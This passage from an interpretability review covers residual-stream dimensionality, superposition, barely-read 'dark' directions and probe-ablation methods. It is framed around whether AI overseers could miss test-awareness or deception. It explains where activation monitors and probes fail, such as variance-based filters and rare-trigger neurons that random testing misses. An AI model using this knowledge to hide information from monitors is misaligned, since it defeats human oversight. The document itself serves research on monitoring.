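The measured number of dimensions depends as much on the inputs as on the formula. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) analyzes six models on short prompts for simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities. It reports that 30 principal components held 40–90% of the variance in residual streams of around 5,000 dimensions. Prompts this similar leave most of a model's abilities unused, so we can't infer from this result how many dimensions the same models use on ordinary text.

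Whether the number of dimensions rises or falls in the middle layers depends on what is measured. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measured how the token positions within one prompt vary together. In all 14 models tested, the effective rank fell to a minimum in the middle layers and then rose. Skean and colleagues report a similar dip. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the last token's activation across many prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance rose sharply in the middle layers. Both results can be true, because the tokens of one prompt may become more alike while different prompts become easier to tell apart.

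### Jobs that need few dimensions

Some tasks can require only a few dimensions of the residual stream. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) cites earlier work that found a four-dimensional subspace for the last digit of a number and a two-dimensional one for weekdays, months and years.

A broader case is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, then a new item for it to match. To find the directions that matter, they computed the covariance between activations in layer 30 of 32 and a matrix of targets across 34 relations. Between 68 and 73 directions accounted for 98% of this covariance, depending on the run.

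They then copied activations from clean runs into corrupted ones. Without copying, the model got 40.0% of items right on corrupted prompts, compared with 66.0% on clean prompts. Copying the full vector at the last position raised accuracy on corrupted prompts to 65.5%. Copying only the part in a 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%, which closes 78.8% of the gap between corrupted and clean prompts. Copying only the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%.

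Despite that last figure, the 4,023 dimensions do contribute once the 73 hold the right values. Copying them along with the 73 raises accuracy from 60.5% to 65.5%.

It is also unclear whether the subspace carries the task itself. Labels for 34 relations could account for at most 34 directions, so a subspace twice that size must reflect finer distinctions than the labels. By layer 30 the model has nearly finished computing, and the copied part may include the answer. Tang and colleagues also inserted the state for a different relation involving the same item, and the model switched to the new relation's answer in 58.8% of cases. This control doesn't show whether the subspace carries the task or the answer, because the inserted state would contain both.

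The same experiment gives a clue about the total, because the directions that work for one task apparently do little for another. A subspace estimated from an unrelated task redirected the model in 3.3% of cases and random subspaces of equal size did so in 2.3%, both close to the 2.5% without any intervention. Tang and colleagues say their results don't show that the full circuit for in-context learning is low-dimensional.

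Xu and colleagues found a much larger subspace for a related task, in which the model supplies the word for a description, such as "raisin" for a dried grape. In Llama-3.1-70B, they found about 1,180 directions, out of a possible 8,192, whose activity agreed across the middle and late layers. They then mismatched the descriptions and words in the prompt's examples, which lowered the log-probability of the right word. Copying in this subspace's activity from the original prompt at around layer 40 restored 91% of the loss.

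Keeping only this subspace in a given layer preserved most of the model's performance, except in the final layers. Removing it lowered the correct word's log-probability by a little over 1 nat in the worst-affected layers, which cuts the probability to about a third. Other directions must therefore partly duplicate the information in this subspace.

Both groups studied Llama-3-8B, where Xu and colleagues found 1,245 dimensions and Tang and colleagues found about 70. The groups selected dimensions differently, one by agreement between layers and the other by a link to the targets. The range of content probably matters too. Xu and colleagues used 1,854 objects, and their subspace had between 1,180 and 1,537 dimensions in all six models, although the models' streams ranged from 2,048 to 8,192 dimensions. Because the count changed so little with model size, it may partly reflect the number of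 objects tested.

### Many channels in one stream

A stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more than 4,096 features (properties that each have their own direction) by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. This works if few features are active at once.

Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, a reader aligned with it gets 1 and the readers for the other two get −0.5. If each reader outputs zero for negative values, only the active feature's reader has a nonzero output. When two features are active, their readers each get 0.5. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reader gets zero.

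Features interfere with each other less in high-dimensional spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. Random errors add up as the square root of their number, so if 49 other features are active at full strength, the interference with any one reading is typically about 7/64, or 0.11. If 32,767 others were active, the interference would be about 2.8, enough to swamp a signal of 1.

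A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions. Wang and colleagues trained versions with 32,768 features, of which 50 could be active at once. Any one token is therefore described with at most 50 directions, but across a large body of text, different features become active and together can span the whole space. The stream can carry more one-dimensional channels than it has dimensions, provided that most of them are inactive most of the time.

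Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Wang and colleagues point out that the success of sparse autoencoders does not directly test it. Their results also show that low-rank activity can interfere with training them. When an autoencoder with a million features was trained in the usual way on attention outputs, 87% of the features were permanently inactive. Starting the features inside the subspace where activity is strong and changing the optimizer together cut this to under 1%.

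Hardly any of the working features pointed into the weak directions, regardless of how the autoencoder was initialized. Those directions may hold no features of their own, or their signals may be too faint for an autoencoder to learn. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the difference would matter to an overseer who relied on autoencoders.

### Forcing layers to send less

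Narrow communication would help engineers split a model's layers across different computers, because an ordinary internet connection is too slow to send the full activations from one computer to the next. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, trained models that send 40 numbers per token position instead of 4,096, a compression of about 100 times.

They constrain the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks so that everything these blocks write lies in one shared 40-dimensional subspace. Sums of vectors in a subspace stay in that subspace, so the layers' accumulated contributions do too. The codes for tokens and positions would not fit, but every computer can store a fixed copy of them. The sender subtracts the fixed codes $E$ from the stream $X$ and transmits

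$$X_{\text{sent}} = (X - E)\,U,$$

where the 40 columns of $U$ span the subspace. The receiver computes $X_{\text{sent}}U^{\top} + E$, which restores $X$ exactly. The subspace itself shifts slowly during training, with an update about every 500 steps.

The constraint barely affected prediction. A compressed model with 640 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, reached a validation perplexity of 12.53 on web text, compared with 12.61 for the same model without compression. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better, and the difference in loss is less than 0.01 nats. On books, perplexity was 12.67 with compression and 12.79 without. A compressed 8-billion-parameter model spread over four regions of the world trained as fast as an uncompressed one in a single region, while the uncompressed model spread over the same four regions was 13 times slower.

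So a transformer can learn well when each layer adds only 40 dimensions of new information per position. But the layers read more than those 40 dimensions, because the token codes, which are high-rank, also reach every layer through the local copies. A text of 1,024 tokens also gives the layers 1,024 separate sets of 40 numbers.

This does not mean that ordinary models are equally narrow. When Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a network without the constraint and compressed its activations by the same factor of 100, using standard methods that included low-rank projection, training failed to converge. They do report that the output matrices of unconstrained models lose rank during training, but they measure this with stable rank, which can be small even when thousands of weaker directions remain in use. The near-full effective rank of MLP outputs in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that these weaker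 directions do remain in use.

The later work on queries, keys and values compressed a different kind of traffic, the keys and values that computers exchange when each holds a different stretch of a long text. It reached over 95% compression without hurting training. In this work, Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that one fixed subspace could be too restrictive for varied data, so their method rotates the subspace slightly for each stretch of text. The traffic for any one stretch stays in a narrow subspace, but different stretches can use different directions.

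### What ordinary training does

Even without such a constraint, training changes how layers align with one another. In *Communication Subspaces Align with Training in ANNs*, Poggi, Mihalas and Mastrovito (2024) took the idea from neuroscience and tested it in ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. Measured by the angles between them, the network's activations and weights were better aligned after training than before, though the effect weakened in deeper layers. Pairs of weight layers also became better aligned throughout the network, whether connected directly, through a branch or by a skip connection, which carries a signal past intermediate layers.

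Better alignment means more of one layer's output lies in the directions to which the next layer is sensitive. It doesn't mean the layers communicate through a narrow subspace, because two subspaces can align perfectly whether they have one dimension or a thousand. Poggi and colleagues conclude that alignment is essential for deep networks to work properly, but comparing networks before and after training can't establish that. Establishing it would require disturbing the alignment in a trained network and checking whether performance fell.

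The evidence from transformers is consistent with individual links and tasks using few dimensions while all of them together use many. A stream of 4,096 dimensions could hold 58 tasks of 70 dimensions each without overlap, and many more if tasks shared directions or were active at different times. A study of one task or one pair of heads would then find a small subspace, while measurements on varied text would find most of the stream in use, as they did in Llama-3.1-8B. The attention output is a partial exception, but even a single layer's attention output occupies a far larger space than any head-to-head channel. Subspace Networks show that layers can communicate through much narrower subspaces, though the only transformers known so far to do this were designed to.

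## What information a later layer can fail to read

If a model behaves differently because it has detected that someone is testing it, some later component must have responded to that information, since information that nothing responds to can't affect behavior. A transformer has almost no room for information that no later component ever responds to. Later components usually do read information that seems to lie outside a channel, but only weakly or some of the time.

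### When nothing downstream responds

Suppose a component adds a change $v$ to the residual stream. A later reader with input matrix $R_k$ receives $R_k v$, so it misses the change only if $v$ lies in the null space of $R_k$. For the change to go entirely unread, $v$ must lie in the null space of every later reader. A single matrix expresses this condition:

$$M = \sum_k R_k^{\top}R_k, \qquad v^{\top}Mv = \sum_k \lVert R_k v\rVert^2.$$

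The terms on the right are squared lengths, so none is negative, and the sum is zero only if every reader receives zero. The unread directions are therefore exactly the null space of $M$. The nonzero eigenvalues of $M$ measure how strongly all the readers together respond along the other directions.

In the three-unit example, one reader takes in $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_3$. Adding a second reader that takes in $x_1 - x_2$ gives $M$ eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 1, so every direction is read. If the second reader's weights are a hundredth as large, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0.0002. The direction (1, −1, 0) is still outside the null space, but a change along it must be a hundred times larger than a change along (1, 1, 0) to move a reader's input as far.

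### Counting the readers in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, one head's value map reads at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so it ignores at least 704. But each of a layer's 12 heads has a query, key and value map of this size. Together they make 12 × 3 × 64 = 2,304 reads, three times the number of dimensions, so they could cover the whole stream. Information can reach later token positions only through keys and values, but those alone make 1,536 reads, twice the number of dimensions.

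This count shows that a layer's heads could cover the whole stream, but their subspaces may overlap and leave part of it unread. The case is stronger for the MLP. Each of its 3,072 neurons reads one direction, so the MLP misses a direction only if that direction is perpendicular to all 3,072. Training starts from random weights, which leave no such direction, and there is no obvious reason why training would create one. The MLP's input matrix is therefore almost certainly full rank, though confirming this would require calculating the rank from the published weights.

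There is one exact exception. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the stream before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give the formula:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average of the vector's entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers that rescale and shift each entry. Adding the same amount to every entry raises the average by that amount, so subtracting the average removes the change. The states (3, 1, 2) and (8, 6, 7) both become (1, −1, 0) before the division. No component can therefore detect a change along the all-ones direction. An overseer could monitor this direction by adding up the entries. Llama and Qwen models use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract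 the average, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

Fewer components are also left to read a layer's output towards the end of the network, and after the last MLP only the unembedding remains. Stolfo and colleagues computed the gains of GPT-2 small's unembedding and found that they drop sharply to nearly zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions. These directions are the closest thing to an unread subspace in this model, and parts of the model use them.

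### Small gains with large effects

A few neurons in GPT-2's last layer have large output weights and write almost entirely into the dozen directions that the unembedding barely reads. They still affect the prediction through the denominator of LayerNorm. A large vector in one of these directions increases the variance, so LayerNorm shrinks the components in all other directions.

Suppose the rest of the centred stream vector has length 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 14.1, so LayerNorm shrinks the rest to 71% of the size it would otherwise have. A gap of 3 between two tokens' scores then falls to 2.1. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the more likely token's probability falls from 95% to 89%.

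Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing each neuron at its average value, once with LayerNorm's scale free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 random neurons, freezing the scale did not significantly change the effect of fixing the neuron. For six of the neurons that write into the nearly unread directions, freezing the scale removed much of that effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found similar neurons in several other models, including one with 7 billion parameters. When GPT-2 copies a repeated sequence, these neurons make it less confident, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

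Sparse autoencoders also find features in the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examined a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. Only 0.4% of the features pointed substantially into the ten least amplified directions, but these made up 40% of the features active on more than a tenth of tokens. Deleting some of them changed the model's confidence far more than deleting random features did, and most of that change disappeared when the researchers froze the normalization scale. Deleting others had almost no effect, so their function is unknown.

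The null-space condition is therefore incomplete. Even when a direction has no gain for any reader, the length of the activation's component along it can affect later layers by changing the normalization scale. The all-ones direction in GPT-2 doesn't have this effect because LayerNorm removes it before computing the variance.

Low gain can also mislead when the scale stays fixed. An unembedding's gain along a direction adds up the effects on every token in the vocabulary, but most tokens have almost no chance of coming next. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, compares two measures of a change. If it moves token $t$'s score by $\delta_t$, measured relative to the average over the vocabulary, and the model gives that token probability $p_t$, they are

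$$D = \sum_t \delta_t^2, \qquad F = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t\,\big(\delta_t - \bar{\delta}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average change weighted by probability. $D$ is how far the scores move, and $F$ approximates how much the prediction changes. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. Raising the score of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The same change to two very unlikely tokens has the same $D$ and almost no effect on the prediction.

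In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu took the final state's component in the 5% of directions with the lowest gain and replaced it with its average value. This moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the prediction several times as much, and it raised the loss several times as much. These directions hold several times their share of the difference between the two most likely tokens, so a small change along them can determine which one the model ranks first.

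The effect varied a lot between documents. It was larger than for random changes in 83–93% of documents relative to how far the scores moved, but in only 47–68% in absolute terms. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu tested only the final state, so it isn't known whether low-gain directions in earlier layers behave the same way. But the eigenvalues of $M$ would have the same weakness, since they also weight every output of every reader equally.

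### Directions the model seldom uses

Later layers can read directions along which activity hardly varies, although training does push their weights toward directions where it varies more. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) explains that each step of gradient descent changes a layer's weights by a multiple of the activation vector it has just received. The learned changes therefore lie along directions that past activity has occupied. In other directions, the weights keep their random initial values. Weight decay, a common part of training, shrinks these values but doesn't make them exactly zero. The argument is also only approximate for language models, whose optimizers usually rescale each weight's update separately.

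If a signal appeared in a seldom-used direction, later layers would probably respond to it. Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) unintentionally put signals in such directions in *ReasonCACHE*. They froze a model's weights and trained a short prefix, a set of key and value vectors that every later token can attend to. These vectors are free parameters, so they can point in directions that no ordinary text would produce. With LLaMA-2 7B, this method beat the best result from putting worked examples in the prompt by 44.8 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems.

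For each head in the last layer, Gupta and colleagues then found the smallest subspace that held 90% of the variance of its ordinary value vectors. In most heads, this subspace took up less than half of the available dimensions. About 80% of the prefix values' "energy" (typically 70–90%) lay outside the subspace.

That figure is less striking than it seems, because it is a ratio of lengths and has no random baseline. Each of these heads has 128 dimensions. If the dominant subspace fills 64 of them, a random vector has $\sqrt{64/128}$, or 71%, of its length outside. If it fills 46, a random vector has 80% outside. Training may therefore not have pushed the prefixes toward unused directions, but only failed to keep them out of those directions. The researchers also did not test whether the part outside the subspace produced the gains, which they could do by deleting that part and measuring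 accuracy again.

*ReasonCACHE* is therefore consistent with the claim that later layers can read low-variance directions, but that claim rests on the difference between variance and gain. Either way, the result is a warning for oversight, because a monitor that kept only the directions with 90% of the variance on ordinary text would discard most of the length of these vectors, even though they had greatly changed the model's behaviour.

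### Ignored by one reader and picked up by another

Information that seems to lie outside a channel may be read by a different component, in a later layer or at a later token. A possible example from brains is preparatory activity in motor cortex, which shapes the coming movement even though the muscles don't respond to it. In language models, the best evidence comes from directions that the unembedding amplifies least.

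Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, named the lowest-gain 5% of these directions the "dark" subspace. He found that the LLaMA 2 models use it mainly for attention sinks, although he had suspected that models might use it for long-range information that shouldn't interfere with the next token. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when it has nothing useful to copy, so heads send their spare attention to the first token, which acts as the sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP adds a very large vector, almost entirely in the dark subspace, to the first token's stream. Heads at later tokens respond to this vector, but copying from it barely disturbs the prediction. The last few layers erase it.

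Cancedda also swapped dark components between texts at the same token position. The first token's state is the same for every text, so the swap left it unchanged. The swap did not cause the sharp rise in loss that came from removing the first token's dark component. He concluded that the dark subspace exists primarily for the attention sink.

*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, October 2026) found that dark components also affect copying. Like the earlier experiment, it left the first token alone, but it measured specific abilities as well as average loss. Models were given 64 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and dark components were swapped between sequences over four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, this cut copying accuracy by up to 95%, to nearly zero for a wide range of layers. In most layers, the swap made predictions on ordinary text only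 slightly worse, which may be why the earlier experiment missed the effect.

They then used passages that contradict what a model has learned, so that its answer could follow either the passage or its memory. In layers 20–23, they shuffled the dark components among the tokens of each prompt. As a control, they shuffled enough directions with middling gain to damage predictions on ordinary text by the same amount. The table gives the share of cases in which the model preferred the target answer. NQ-Swap and ConflictQA test whether the model follows the passage, and Cities tests factual recall with no passage.

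| Model and test | No change | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA | 98% | 99% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, Cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConflictQA | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Qwen3-8B, the dark directions clearly matter for using the prompt but hardly matter for recall. The effect is much weaker in Llama, so it is too early to treat this as a general property of language models. Strengthening the dark component made both models follow the passage more often, though in Llama the benefit faded with larger increases. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that the information acts through attention heads but have not identified which ones.

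A dark component that is short relative to the whole vector is also a crude sign that the model is more likely to make claims its source text doesn't support. The ratio of the two lengths, used alone, had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.77, depending on the model and task. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad answer above a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The same ratio for intermediate or random directions scored close to that.

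An overseer can't dismiss a signal just because one readout doesn't pick it up. For instance, applying the unembedding directly to a middle layer's activations would show almost nothing of their dark component, but a probe on the full activation vector could still find it.

### Read by nothing

Some information goes unread because of where it is in the computation. When a model processes a prompt, the last layer's output at each position goes only to the unembedding, and the software uses only the prediction at the last position. So nothing the last layer adds at earlier positions can affect the reply.

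An overseer might still want to read information that later layers don't. It can show what a model has computed, much as a programmer can learn what a program did from a log file that the program never opens. If no reader responds along a direction, a small change along it has no effect on the loss. Training on behaviour therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to remove information there, and no pressure to keep it accurate or in the same place.

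Later layers may still read information that doesn't change the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that handle both pictures and text, and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the image from the hidden states and from the final token scores, or logits.

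In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer recovered the target object's colour with 85% accuracy, against 12% for guessing. Accuracy was 14% when the probe used only the scores for "yes" and "no", and 84% when it used a few dozen of the highest scores. The recovered information included colours and other properties that the question hadn't mentioned. Background details were harder to recover. A probe's estimate of the number of other objects was off by 0.6 on average using the hidden states, 1.8 using the top two scores, and 0.8 using several hundred scores.

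So the unembedding reads much of this information and passes it on to the scores for tokens that the model is very unlikely to choose. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat this mainly as a privacy risk, because many companies let users see the top 20 scores. The probe recovered the colour with 48% accuracy from those scores alone. An overseer may therefore be able to see some of what a model has registered without access to its activations. The experiment did not test dark directions, and it shows only that a probe can recover the information, which doesn't establish that the model uses it.

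### Read only under rare conditions

An overseer should worry most about a reader that has no output on nearly every input. The simplest example is an MLP neuron with a threshold. Suppose its output is zero until the stream's value along some direction reaches 10, and rises with the value after that. If the value stays between 0 and 3 on ordinary text, moving it from 2 to 3 or deleting it has no effect, but raising it to 12 activates the neuron. Attention can produce the same pattern, because a head copies information from a token only when it attends to that token.

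The matrix $M$ doesn't miss such a reader, because the weights are there. But it can't distinguish it from thousands of ordinary neurons that also have some weight on the direction. Measuring actual responses has the opposite problem. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) defines a version of $M$ for nonlinear layers:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} J(x)^{\top}J(x),$$

where $J(x)$ describes how the next layer responds to small changes on input $x$, and the sum runs over $N$ inputs. This shows which directions matter on the data, but it averages over inputs. A reader with a gain of 1 on one input in 10,000 contributes 0.0001, exactly as much as a reader with a gain of 0.01 on every input. The latter might be harmless, while the former might control what the model does when it sees a particular phrase. And an overseer who tested 1,000 random inputs would have only about a 10% chance of including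 one that triggers the rare reader.

This argument is based on how the components work, not on experiments. But it means that an overseer can't conclude that a direction is unread just because changing it produces no response on ordinary inputs. They would also need to test larger changes, and prompts that resemble the conditions they are worried about.

### Has anyone found dangerous content there?

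Nobody appears to have found that refusal, deception or awareness of being tested is encoded specifically in directions that later layers barely read. The closest findings concern how confident a model is, whether it follows its source text, and whether its answer is wrong.

The last of these comes from *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small network to detect false answers from the dark part of the final state. The network reached an AUROC of 0.93 on one set of trivia questions answered by Qwen-2.5-7B. On another set it scored 0.84, compared with 0.68 with randomly chosen directions from the same unembedding. The researchers argue that the dark directions hold the model's reasoning and that the unembedding filters them out before the model produces a token.

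The detector seems to work, but the explanation is doubtful. Xu found that removing the same directions in Llama-3.1-8B changed the most likely token more often than random removals of equal length did, so the unembedding doesn't filter them out. If these directions carry much of the difference between the two leading tokens, the detector may be responding to uncertainty between two answers. That uncertainty would also predict errors, but nobody has tested this explanation.

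So far, everything researchers have shown to matter in these directions is either read by a later part of the network or acts through the normalization scale. This is weak evidence about deception, because hardly anyone seems to have looked for deception in these directions. A proper search would train a deception probe on the dark directions alone, compare it with probes on equally many random directions, and then change the dark component to see whether the deceptive behaviour changed.

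## Information a probe can decode but the model does not use

Later layers respond at least weakly to almost every direction of the residual stream, but much of what a probe finds may still make no difference to what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives several reasons why a probe can score well without finding anything the model uses. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with its target, as word frequency does with part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

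The usual test of use is an intervention that removes what the probe reads partway through a run.

### Removing what a probe reads

Projecting a linear probe's direction $w$ out of an activation vector $x$ gives

$$x' = x - \frac{w^{\top}x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

In the three-unit example, this is the step that took both (3, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 2) to (2, 2, 2).

In a real network, one projection is rarely enough, because other directions also carry some of the same information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step, in a method called iterative nullspace projection:

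1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activation vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space, which deletes the directions it used.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label.

Each new classifier uses directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the final vectors lie in the null space of every classifier. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still got 85% right, so the method removes only what a linear classifier can find.

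In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode. They removed the property from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, and measured how well it could still predict words. Removing many directions hurts accuracy regardless of what they encode, so as a control they also removed an equal number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the model the property's true labels and retrained the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property can account for the damage.

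The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
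| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries with accuracy well above chance, yet removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information clearly hurt it. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

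Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy has almost no correlation with a property's importance. That claim is fragile because it rests on six properties and uses raw accuracy. Raw accuracy makes the named-entity probe look better than it is, since guessing alone scores 86%. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats guessing, the rank correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77. But the drops also tend to be larger when more directions are removed, so neither correlation is strong evidence. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because they are a clear case of information that a probe can decode but the last step doesn't need.

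Even in these runs, "unused" applies only to one layer and one task. BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% when they removed random directions. Removing the phrase information from a middle layer had a larger effect. Later layers can also rebuild what an experimenter removes. With the word visible, deleting 12-class part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points.

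### Why deleting one direction proves little

Many studies delete only the direction their probe found and do not repeat the process. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why the effect of that deletion, whether large or small, does not settle whether the model needs the information.

Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the direction the probe reads leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can decode $y$ perfectly from the second copy. If the network uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though $y is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network never used $y$.

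Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained on artificial tasks. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by about a third, while a refitted probe still scored 100%. In networks that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, or the running product of a series of permutations, the same deletion reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Taken at face value, this small drop means that these networks hardly used the information their probes decoded.

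Iterative projection led to the opposite conclusion. It removed 78–98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of two tasks and five kinds of network, while random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%. Many runs reached the limit of 100 of the 128 directions before the probes fell to chance, so the erasure was often incomplete.

The exception was a state-space model called Mamba. After 23 projections at its last layer, a newly trained probe scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet the network solved the odd-or-even task as well as before. Only a normalization step and the output map follow that layer, so the vector must still have contained the answer in a form that linear probes missed. Even a complete linear erasure with no effect on behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the information.

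The number of directions removed matters less than whether a newly trained probe fails afterwards. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection did, with less damage to the rest of the space. It removed the direction between the averages of the two groups, rather than one taken from a classifier's weights. In the example above, that direction is (1, 1), and projecting it out deletes both copies.

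*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates the removal of a property by its completeness, $C$, which is how thoroughly it removes the target property, and its selectivity, $S$, which is how well it leaves other properties unchanged. Their harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, gives a single reliability score. This score is zero when either measure is zero, so doing nothing scores zero despite being perfectly selective, as does wiping the whole vector despite being complete.

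Some researchers have begun to treat an incomplete removal as inconclusive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined probes for whether a statement is true and found the answer still fully decodable after removing the probe's direction. It classes the experiment as "uninterpretable rather than negative". Swapping values between inputs, as *The Objective Decides* (2026) proposes for networks that simulate physical systems, avoids the damage caused by deletion. But if it swaps only one copy, it can also miss information the network uses. In the example, replacing the first $y$ has no effect on a network that reads the second.

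### Nesting depth in bracket sequences

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies two-layer transformers trained on strings such as "([{}])", in which every bracket must close in the right order. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The prediction doesn't depend on how many brackets are open (the depth) or how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure (the distance).

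The depth probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true values. The distance probe's correlated at only 0.35, which is weak for something the paper describes as strongly decodable. Removing the depth directions had no effect in the models trained on harder versions of the task. Removing eight distance directions, out of 64, lowered accuracy on long-range brackets by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random ones lowered it by 48.5. The model's final step apparently depends on directions that the distance probe does not use.

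By contrast, blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point.

The safer conclusion is that depth and distance no longer matter by the end of the computation, not that these models ignore them. The probes read the stream after the last block, when attention has already found the matching bracket, so removing their directions there comes too late to disturb the search. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys that direct the search. Attention to the right bracket, normally above 0.98 of the total, fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They give no matching figure for random directions in that test, but think attention probably uses this information. Jiang's networks needed depth in their bracket task because depth was the answer they had to give.

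### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction matter in a larger language model. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give incorrect "True" or "False" answers to factual questions. A probe on layer 20 still separated true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98.

They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked these by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the gap between the scores for "True" and "False" was to a small change in the feature. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. That is about 20 times as many as expected by chance, but the other 88 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the gap was most sensitive.

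Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The next table compares removing sets of 16 features, averaged over five samples of statements, with removing the whole probe direction.

| What was removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
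|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's reading in practice | 17.6% | 40% |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 6% |
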